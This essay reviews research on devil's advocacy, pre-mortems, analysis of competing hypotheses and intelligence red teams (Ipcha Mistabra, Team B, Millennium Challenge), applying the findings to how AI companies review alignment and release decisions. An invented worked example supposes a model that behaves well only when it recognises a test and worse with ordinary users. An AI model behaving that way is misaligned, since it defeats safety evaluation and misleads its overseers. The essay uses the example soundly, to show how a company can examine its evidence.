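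One possible reason is that the role gives people who already disagree an opening to say so. If so, it would be little help to a company where nobody disagrees. It's also unclear whether the groups that pulled back made better decisions. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether pulling back was rational. Past losses don't always predict future ones. An AI company deciding whether to continue with a disappointing approach to alignment would face the same uncertainty, since it could give up too early or carry on too long.

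### Earlier experiments that favoured devil's advocates

Management researchers had been testing devil's advocates for decades, usually alongside a related method called dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to present an opposing plan. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan asked groups to analyse a business case and had judges rate each group's assumptions and plans. Groups that used either method scored higher than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied.

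A follow-up, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), studied middle managers on a fast track to promotion as they worked on strategic decisions over several sessions. It again found that the two methods led to better decisions than consensus. Members of groups using those methods said they re-examined their assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. With practice, the managers made better decisions in less time, whichever approach they used.

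In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than their members did on average, while consensus groups showed no significant improvement over theirs. Discussion in the consensus groups may therefore have added little.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or unchallenged expert advice. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical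 inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who weren't. This is useful evidence about how people respond to criticism, but an individual who reads a critique doesn't have to argue or reach agreement with colleagues.

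One attempt to repeat the 1986 experiment got different results. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the written case with a computer game in which sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers each ran a company. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research than those using devil's advocacy, consensus or no assigned method. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. But each condition had only four student groups and two manager groups, and spending more on factories and research isn't necessarily a better decision.

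Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocates, while the case and field studies, mostly on practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. This could reflect a difference between students and managers, or it could arise because organisations that let researchers try a method on their real strategy are already willing to hear criticism.

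### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between Schweiger's and Nemeth's findings comes from their different comparisons. Schweiger's experiments compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus, while Nemeth's compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. A devil's advocate could easily be better than no challenge but worse than sincere dissent.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in Nemeth's management experiment the devil's advocates didn't increase the number of solutions. The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Schweiger's judges graded plans that groups had written after working through criticism, and a good objection can improve a plan even if it changes nobody's overall view. Nemeth recorded what people thought, or could come up with, after the discussion. So a devil's advocate might improve a document while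 leaving the people who wrote it more confident in their original position. In an AI company, that could mean a more thorough risk report and executives less inclined to doubt its conclusion.

The studies also used different methods to measure whether people reconsidered their views. The middle managers reported that they had re-examined their assumptions. In the injury-case experiment, researchers coded the thoughts that participants wrote down and found that participants mostly defended their starting position. People can sincerely believe they have reconsidered a view when they have mainly rehearsed their reasons for it, so the written thoughts are probably better evidence.

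Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the improvement, which is the procedure that devil's advocacy introduces along with an opponent. A group that has to set out its plan, hear criticism and respond will be more methodical than one told to reach agreement. If the procedure is the reason, a company might get much of the benefit from a well-designed review, whoever acts as the critic.

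Disagreement doesn't reliably help in established teams either. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of conflict in teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and poor performance may itself cause teams to argue more. Still, it is a reason not to assume that what helps three students choose a pilot will help colleagues who have to keep working together.

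### From the laboratory to a company

The pilot experiment took about 100 minutes and paid students €9. Those whose group found the best candidate could also win a music voucher in a raffle. Nobody risked a promotion, a friendship or shares in the company by disagreeing. Nemeth attributes much of the power of sincere dissent to the courage it shows, but the accomplice in the management experiment didn't need courage to raise scripted objections.

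In a company, an employee first has to decide whether to speak, but the scripted experiments leave out this decision. Including it could reverse the usual finding that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent. If people with real doubts keep quiet to protect their careers, a devil's advocate with permission to object may be the only critic a meeting hears. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is useless if nobody expresses it. They recommend including several different opinions rather than one dissenter, partly because a lone dissenter is under more pressure to conform.

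Experiments on strangers may also be a poor guide to colleagues. In an experiment reported in *Group Composition and Decision Making*, groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues. Colleagues might therefore be better than strangers at pooling what they know, which would leave less for a dissenter to add.

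The middle managers' improvement with practice suggests that one session may understate what these methods can do. But none of these experiments followed a devil's advocate through a year of meetings with the same colleagues, who might learn to take the objections seriously or to ignore them. Fjermestad also notes that the experiments leave out leadership. In the pilot experiment, all three members had equal power and the decision had to be unanimous, so any of them could block it, whereas an employee who objects to the release of an AI model usually can't block the release.

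The participants also knew that a right answer existed and that their colleagues held part of it, so they had good reason to keep talking. People who disagree about alignment can't be sure of either, and some of them, such as Leike and Hubinger, already draw on the same evidence. More discussion can bring out facts that only one person knows, but it may not help much when everyone has the facts and interprets them differently.

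Even if mixed groups make better decisions, forming them isn't always practical. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that an organisation has to know people's opinions in advance and be free to choose a new group for each decision. An AI company could do this to review a single release, if it employed people who disagreed. Its board and senior executives make many decisions together over several years, so changing the mix of opinions among them would mean hiring or promoting people who disagree.

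## Experiments on pre-mortems and structured analytic techniques

A company can use pre-mortems and structured analytic techniques without changing who attends its meetings. In a pre-mortem, the whole team looks for faults in the plan, so nobody has to be the lone dissenter. Pre-mortems tend to lower people's confidence and bring out more objections, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. Analysis of competing hypotheses, the best-known structured analytic technique, didn't make intelligence analysts more accurate and may have made them slightly less so.

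### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice reservations during planning. The exercise has four steps.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
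3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the team has recorded them all.
4. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

If a leader asks what might go wrong, "nothing much" is an acceptable answer. It isn't one if the project has already failed.

Klein gives the example of a team building software for military planners. In the pre-mortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to it, and the project succeeded.

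In that case the team already had the objection and the solution, and the exercise gave people an excuse to mention them. A pre-mortem should help most, then, where staff have doubts they keep to themselves. Sincere optimists could write a long list of reasons for failure without believing any of them, much as Nemeth's devil's advocates voiced objections because that was their role. The experiments on pre-mortems compared them with other exercises, not with a sincere dissenter, so they don't settle this.

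### What the 30% figure measured

Advocates of pre-mortems often cite 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, Collins points out that the increase of about 30% was in the number of reasons people came up with. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If someone thinks of 13 reasons instead of 10, the three extra ones might be important or trivial.

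The claim has become more garbled as it has spread. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* states that people who imagine an event has already occurred have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which would be worse than a coin toss for a yes-or-no outcome.

In the 1989 experiments, whether the researchers presented the outcome as certain mattered more than whether they set it in the past or the future. A leader who says the project will definitely fail next year might therefore get much the same effect as one who says it failed last year. Saying only that it might fail would probably lose much of the benefit.

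### Lower confidence and better lists

Later experiments tested the whole pre-mortem exercise, and several used confidence as their measure of success. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins that tested five ways of evaluating a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak on 178 university students. Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. All the students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

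The students were right to regain confidence in the plan if the solutions would have worked. But they may also have felt reassured because the exercise looked thorough. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because nobody carried out the plan.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a more mundane plan, in which a university gives people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined complete failure lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone rather than in a group made no significant difference to confidence, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The result is still some reason to think that a company could collect reasons for failure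 privately, which would help anyone who didn't want to read theirs out in front of a manager.

The best evidence that pre-mortems produce better objections is a 2016 experiment, summarised by Collins, on people with relevant experience. Gallop and colleagues put 101 programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Some teams brainstormed and others did a pre-mortem. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both, and they recommended better changes to the plan.

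The researchers based the task on a real project, so they also knew which unexpected problems the original planners had missed. Pre-mortem teams found more of these problems. This comes closer to measuring foresight than counting reasons does, but the experiment had only about 20 teams and one historical case.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex, have used pre-mortems on real projects. EFCOG, a group of companies that run US Energy Department facilities, reviewed 39 of them spanning almost eight years. It reported that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. The reviewers were practitioners who already favoured pre-mortems, and they ran no controlled experiment.

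### What people do with the list

Finding a risk is useful only if somebody acts on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in total, through a pre-mortem early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 different reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams scaled back their designs.

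The teams had found a remedy for nearly every problem, and most of the remedies evidently let them keep the game they wanted. An AI company that wanted to release a model could likewise list 18 ways the release might go wrong, attach a mitigation to each, and never seriously consider waiting.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, found another way people can list failures without learning much from them. They ran three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. Depending on the experiment, others imagined doing well, imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad, or weren't asked to imagine anything.

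The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who did it tended to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction.

People predicting a basketball game can't control it, so they are often right to cite outside causes. They have more control over a health goal, so citing outside causes is harder to justify there. When Klein describes a pre-mortem on a billion-dollar sustainability project, both reasons he quotes for the imagined failure are also outside causes. One is that interest waned when the chief executive retired, and the other is that a government agency revised its policies. Staff at an AI company might similarly imagine that a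 rival forced them to rush or that a hacker stole the model, and spend less time on the possibility that their own safety tests were badly designed.

In a rare test of performance, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure. They used a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is encouraging, but people deciding whether to release an AI model don't find out within minutes whether their plan worked, as the cadets did, and unlike the cadets, they have reason to want a particular plan approved.

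In a related experiment with 72 people, a pre-mortem produced about as many reasons and solutions as asking for the worst-case scenario. In another, with 82 people, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. So pre-mortems may have some advantage over other ways of asking people to imagine disaster, but probably not a large one.

### Lawyers who listed reasons they might lose

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The proper measure is calibration. For example, if someone is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Most pre-mortem experiments couldn't measure this because they had no real predictions or real outcomes.

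*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested whether American lawyers predict case results more accurately after listing reasons they might fail. Each lawyer chose a case they expected to go to trial, stated the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimated their chance of getting it. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to list such reasons before estimating. When the cases ended, the researchers compared 481 predictions with the results.

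The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Listing reasons they might fail before making their predictions didn't improve their calibration either. Earlier research had found that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions became more realistic when they thought of arguments against those answers, but the lawyers were predicting the success of their own work.

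The exercise wasn't a full pre-mortem, because the lawyers worked alone and considered why they might fail instead of imagining that they had failed and explaining why. If pre-mortems work because participants treat failure as certain, the study may have left out what makes them effective. It is still one of the more relevant results for AI companies, because the lawyers were professionals with a stake in the outcome. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues note that lawyers need to show confidence to attract and reassure clients, and that this may affect what they believe even when they are trying to be realistic. AI companies similarly need to reassure investors, customers and recruits.

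### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have done the most to build doubt into their procedures. For years, structured analytic techniques were optional. Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring American agencies to use them, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Britain and other allies made similar reforms, though hardly anyone had tested whether the techniques worked.

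One of the best-known structured analytic techniques is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists all the possible explanations and all the relevant evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). After removing evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the answer depends on a few debatable ratings, reports the conclusion and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

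Suppose an AI company wants to know why its new model behaves well in safety tests. The model may be aligned, or it may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. The evidence and ratings in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Aligned | Recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well in the standard tests | +2 | +2 |
| Often remarks in its reasoning that it may be in a test | 0 | +2 |
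| Behaves worse with ordinary users than in tests | −1 | +2 |
| Behaved well in one test disguised as ordinary use | +1 | −2 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** |

The first row is the most useful part of the exercise. The analyst strikes out good results in the standard tests because they fit both explanations equally well, even though they may be the company's favourite evidence.

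The total is the least useful part of ACH. ACH favours "aligned" because there is less evidence against it, but adding up all the ratings in the other three rows gives "aligned" 0 and "recognises tests" +2, which reverses the result. ACH ignores the positive ratings because people too easily find support for whatever they believe. That makes sense if one contrary fact can refute an explanation, but the disguised test doesn't refute anything here, since the model may have seen through the disguise.

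Probability theory combines the same evidence differently. Suppose the remarks about tests are three times as likely if the model recognises tests as if it is aligned, and the bad behaviour with users is four times as likely. Suppose the result of the disguised test is three times as likely if the model is aligned. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, together they are 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 times as likely if the model recognises tests. Someone who was 90% sure the model was aligned should now be 69% sure, and someone who was 50% sure should now be 20% sure.

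ACH does not record these starting points, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree on every rating in the matrix and still not find out why they disagree about the model.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half took the organisation's usual half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) before working on the test problem, and were told to use it. The rest had the training afterwards and could approach the problem however they liked. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

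The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man (such as his age and languages), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The right answer was Conda, the most likely tribe at 46%, ahead of Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%).

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
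| Considered which evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

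(Some totals for untrained analysts are lower because not all of them used a scoring rule or wrote down enough to judge.)

Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did more of what careful analysts are supposed to do, but were no better at finding the answer than analysts who didn't use it. Both groups scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

Leaving out the tribes' sizes was a serious omission. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 facts alone would have made Acanda seem about as likely as Conda, even though Acanda was only 5% of the population and Conda was 30%. ACH gives no guidance on such background information, and the analysts who used ACH mostly ignored the sizes. But half of the untrained analysts considered them, and the untrained group as a whole was no more accurate, so other mistakes must have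 mattered too.

Only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule about relying solely on inconsistent evidence, so the experiment may not show how well ACH works when it is applied correctly. But these analysts had just been trained and had the steps in front of them, and a company couldn't count on its staff to do better. Dhami and colleagues also think that most of the analysts who broke the rule were right to, because it throws away useful information. The British defence ministry departs from the rule in its handbook, where it tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

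After the task, the same analysts estimated on a questionnaire the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. The estimates should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% among untrained analysts and 177% among those using ACH. The typical estimate was off by 21 percentage points in the untrained group and 26 in the ACH group, compared with 33 for numbers picked at random. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped.

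Simple arithmetic helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, the average error for all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers then reduced it to 9, 61% below the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people.

Some of this improvement would occur even with random numbers, which also get closer to the right answer when adjusted and averaged because extreme answers cancel out. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not, so part of the improvement came from what the analysts knew.

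### How a technique can add bias or noise

These techniques can make judgements worse in at least two ways, by pushing them in the wrong direction or by making them more erratic. Intelligence professionals who favour the techniques often assume that using them can do no harm.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may make judgments less accurate because it ignores supporting evidence and prior probabilities. A pre-mortem could also make them less accurate by lowering the confidence of people who were already underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found such underconfidence in intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts in 2014. An AI company full of optimists is probably overconfident about alignment, but some of its staff may be too pessimistic about a particular safeguard.

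The second problem is that ACH's instructions don't specify when evidence is "inconsistent" (−1) and when it is "highly inconsistent" (−2). In the example above, a reviewer who gave the disguised test a −1 instead of a −2 would get a tie. If the same reviewer also gave the bad behaviour with users a −2, "recognises tests" would win. Reviewers could therefore agree about which way every piece of evidence pointed and still reach different conclusions. Ties were common in practice. Of the analysts trained in ACH, 80% ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could assess.

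Earlier experiments on ACH give little reason to be more hopeful, and most were too small to prove much. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among people with experience of analysis, who had been less biased to start with. In another, by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students all used a version of ACH designed for teamwork. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. If that holds more generally, ACH is least reliable in like-minded groups, which most need a check on confirmation bias.

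Reviewers disagree widely about this literature. Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. That conclusion is hard to defend because most of the experiments were tiny, several lacked a proper comparison group, and almost none measured accuracy.

### The practitioners' reply

Practitioners have some good replies, including that the experiment with the four tribes was nothing like their work. They point out that real evidence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading, and that nobody gives analysts a table of probabilities. Dhami and colleagues respond that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one.

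This is convincing about weighing evidence, but not about thinking of explanations. In real investigations, people may fail because the right explanation never occurs to them, and a technique that makes them list alternatives could help even if its scoring system is poor. The experiment couldn't have detected that benefit because the analysts already knew that there were four tribes.

Practitioners also value the matrix for its transparency. It lets a manager or colleague see what evidence an analyst used, and Heuer argued that it can help a group see where its members disagree and make the argument less personal. There is some support for this, as 23 of the 25 analysts using ACH identified all 12 facts about the captive, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts. The ACH group was also much better at judging how useful each fact was, although this didn't make them more accurate.

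But a matrix makes someone's reasoning transparent only if their conclusion comes from it, and for nine of the 25 trained analysts it didn't. A manager who checked those nine matrices would not have been checking the reasons for the conclusions. The untrained analysts' conclusions matched their working in every case where the researchers could tell. Dhami and colleagues add that there is still little evidence on whether ACH helps people who work together.

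### Examining a company's own safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For an AI model, it might rest on test results, safeguards and claims about how the model will behave after release. Pre-mortems and structured analytic techniques could help a company find flaws in its own safety case, provided the company doesn't treat having used them as evidence that the model is safe.

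A pre-mortem on a safety case would begin with the leader announcing that the company had released the model, that the model had caused serious harm, and that the safety case had been wrong. The last part might keep people from blaming the whole disaster on rivals or bad luck, although nobody seems to have tested this. The leader could also require each person to name at least one failure in the company's own work. People should write their lists of causes separately and preferably submit them anonymously.

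The game developers' experience suggests that the company should also decide beforehand what would make it delay the release. Otherwise, staff will probably look for a mitigation for each problem and keep the release date. Holding the exercise before anyone has announced that date would help.

A useful matrix lists the alternatives to "the model is aligned" and shows which test results would look different if one of them were true. This could show that much of the safety case rests on evidence that would look the same under each explanation. There is no good reason to add up the scores. The matrix also needs to include the awkward explanations, which a team of optimists may leave out or rate low. Someone who believes one of those explanations would be better placed to say what evidence it predicts.

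For the final judgement, the company could ask several people to write down separate probabilities that the safety case is wrong, and then average them. Averaging is quick and reduces random error, but not errors that everyone shares. To find out whether its staff are too hopeful, a company would have to ask them for predictions it can check within weeks or months, such as whether outside testers will get past a particular safeguard, and record how often they are right. American intelligence agencies have tried something similar with an internal prediction market, where analysts' forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts made by conventional means on the same questions.

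A company would also have to decide how much of a pre-mortem to write down. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems on government strategy, warn that the results may leak and undermine support for a plan, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken or stall it. They held theirs quietly, within a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI company has similar reasons for secrecy, including lawsuits and the press. But a small trusted group is likely to share the leaders' outlook, and without a record the board can't tell whether anyone raised a serious objection or what the company did about it. The company could give the board a list of the objections without names, and its response to each. This would protect the participants, but not the company if the list leaked.

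## Red teams in intelligence and the military

Armies and intelligence agencies have employed people to challenge their thinking for at least half a century, with far more at stake than in any experiment. Their red teams are usually separate from the group that made the plan and can take objections to that group's superiors, which participants in a pre-mortem usually can't do. In four well-known cases, senior people heard the challengers, but it is much harder to show that the challengers changed the main decision in any of them.

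### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence did not foresee the attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973. Israel responded partly by trying to make its intelligence less uniform. According to *7 October* (Bar, 2024), two civilian agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, formed their own analysis departments, which could take their estimates straight to political leaders. Military intelligence gave a new unit, called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), a mandate to challenge its own assessments.

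Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, Hamas attacked from Gaza. Military intelligence had believed that Hamas was deterred. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a letter in which the head of the unit described four attempts to dispute this. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. The officer made this case in notes written on 21 and 26 September, which went to decision-makers across the army and the government, and also made it at an annual strategy session and at a debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

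If the letter is accurate, the unit easily passed the first two of the four tests, because it dissented and its dissent reached the top at least ten days before the attack. It failed the third, since the army kept treating Hamas as deterred. But the officer wrote the letter on 3 December, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a strong reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. The reported argument also explains why Hamas might want a confrontation but not what kind, so a general who fully accepted it might have prepared for rockets.

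Lower-ranking personnel had more specific information. An intelligence document that circulated in the army's Gaza Division on 19 September described plans to raid bases and settlements and take up to 250 hostages, according to an Israeli broadcaster's report carried by Nordot. The army's worst-case scenario was a few dozen attackers crossing at three points. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior officers by email that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Soldiers watching the border had also raised concerns, and Lawfare describes a pattern of senior officers ignoring juniors.

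The official dissenter could give the leadership a general argument, but the people who sincerely disagreed and knew the details had very little access. A devil's advocate unit might be more useful if it spent more of its time finding people who already have objections and less time thinking up its own.

On the fourth test, the unit was not abolished, but Bar writes that it lost officers, that its commander's rank fell, and that it no longer mattered by October 2023.

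The 1973 war embarrassed American intelligence too. On the day it began, the CIA's daily bulletin reported that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to whatever the analysts agreed on. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how his staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed the managers it would affect. The managers objected that role-players drift towards extreme positions, that many papers had tight deadlines, and that a second opinion would confuse policymakers. The staff noted that the managers preferred the options least likely to have any real effect. In the end, Colby got neither a unit to challenge the analysts nor a rule requiring such challenges.

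Some of those objections were reasonable, and Nemeth's later laboratory findings supported the one about role-players. But if an AI company asks its research and product managers to design the review of their own work, they will probably prefer one that won't interfere with it.

### Team B

Two years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, did challenge American intelligence for being too relaxed about the Soviet Union. The board believed that the official estimates understated Soviet nuclear forces.

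The board had grounds for its complaint. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, reviews decades of estimates and finds large errors in both directions. In 1957, analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They later underestimated the Soviet force. In 1964, they expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371.

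Colby resisted the board's proposal, but the next director, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three outside teams got access to the same secret data as the official analysts. Two studied technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and its members leaned heavily towards a darker view of Soviet aims. General Daniel Graham, who had worked on Colby's failed plan for devil's advocates, attended its first meeting, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

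Team B argued that the official analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. In its view they were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and might soon expect to be strong enough to do so. Garthoff compares its estimates with what historians later learned:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
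| SS-16 mobile missile | Criticised the official forecast that the programme would stay small | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It didn't |
| Military spending | Civilian needs were unlikely to hold back strategic forces | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending and didn't raise it for nine years |
| Balance of power within ten years | Soviet leaders might well expect superiority | A weakening Soviet Union was pressing for disarmament |

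Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. The official estimates of the period were already generally too high. The board had noticed a run of underestimates, but it recruited people to correct this only after the estimates had become too high.

Team B had able defenders. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) criticised the team's one-sided membership, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that this was the point, because finding out why a group keeps making the same mistake means asking people who don't share its assumptions. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to consider which side was right, which he said was necessary to judge the quality of an estimate.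 Wallop was correct, though the later evidence favours the analysts over Team B. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B's criticism of how the analysts worked, such as their habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. That criticism could be right even if Team B's conclusions were worse than the analysts'.

The committee found that the two technical teams had a useful exchange with the agencies, but that the choice of members for the third team had settled its conclusions in advance. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous outsiders. Someone then leaked the dispute, and a newspaper reported that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate, which the committee said was false. Garthoff found that the team made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious, but otherwise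 had little direct effect on the estimates.

Judged by the four tests, Team B was independent of the agencies it criticised but not of the board that wanted the criticism. It got the attention of senior officials but changed the official document only slightly. The leak gave it a second audience among people arguing for more defence spending. The exercise took place only once, and President Carter abolished the board in 1977.

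An AI company that tried to correct optimism by bringing in pessimists would face a similar problem. A panel made up entirely of people who expect alignment to fail would find problems that optimists had missed, but its overall verdict would mostly reflect whom the company had invited. The Senate committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with a wider range of opinion on each panel. The experience of the two technical teams also suggests that the two sides are more likely to learn from each other when they debate a narrow question, such as whether a particular test measures what it is supposed to, than when they debate an adversary's ultimate aims.

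### Millennium Challenge 2002

Team B could not test its theory of Soviet strategy on anyone, but in Millennium Challenge, a war game held in the summer of 2002, the US military gave a challenger simulated missiles, ships and aircraft to attack with. The game cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. It combined real troops with computer simulations to assess new ideas about how to win wars quickly, including "operational net assessment", a method of pooling intelligence so that commanders could anticipate an enemy's moves.

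Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force, which had no access to the plans of Blue, the American side. His classified report, Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, written soon after the event, lists the restrictions Red worked under. Red could not start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. Blue's ships were already in the Gulf when play began, and the organisers had not let Red mine the waters or fire at the ships on their way in. By Van Riper's count, Blue also fired 67 more interceptors of one type than it could have had by 2007, the year in which the scenario was set.

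Red struck first anyway and defeated the simulated fleet in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The organisers then brought most of the fleet back. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage judged that Red had knocked out major warships and amphibious ships, but the control group ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the control group had worked backwards from the smallest loss that would let Blue carry on.

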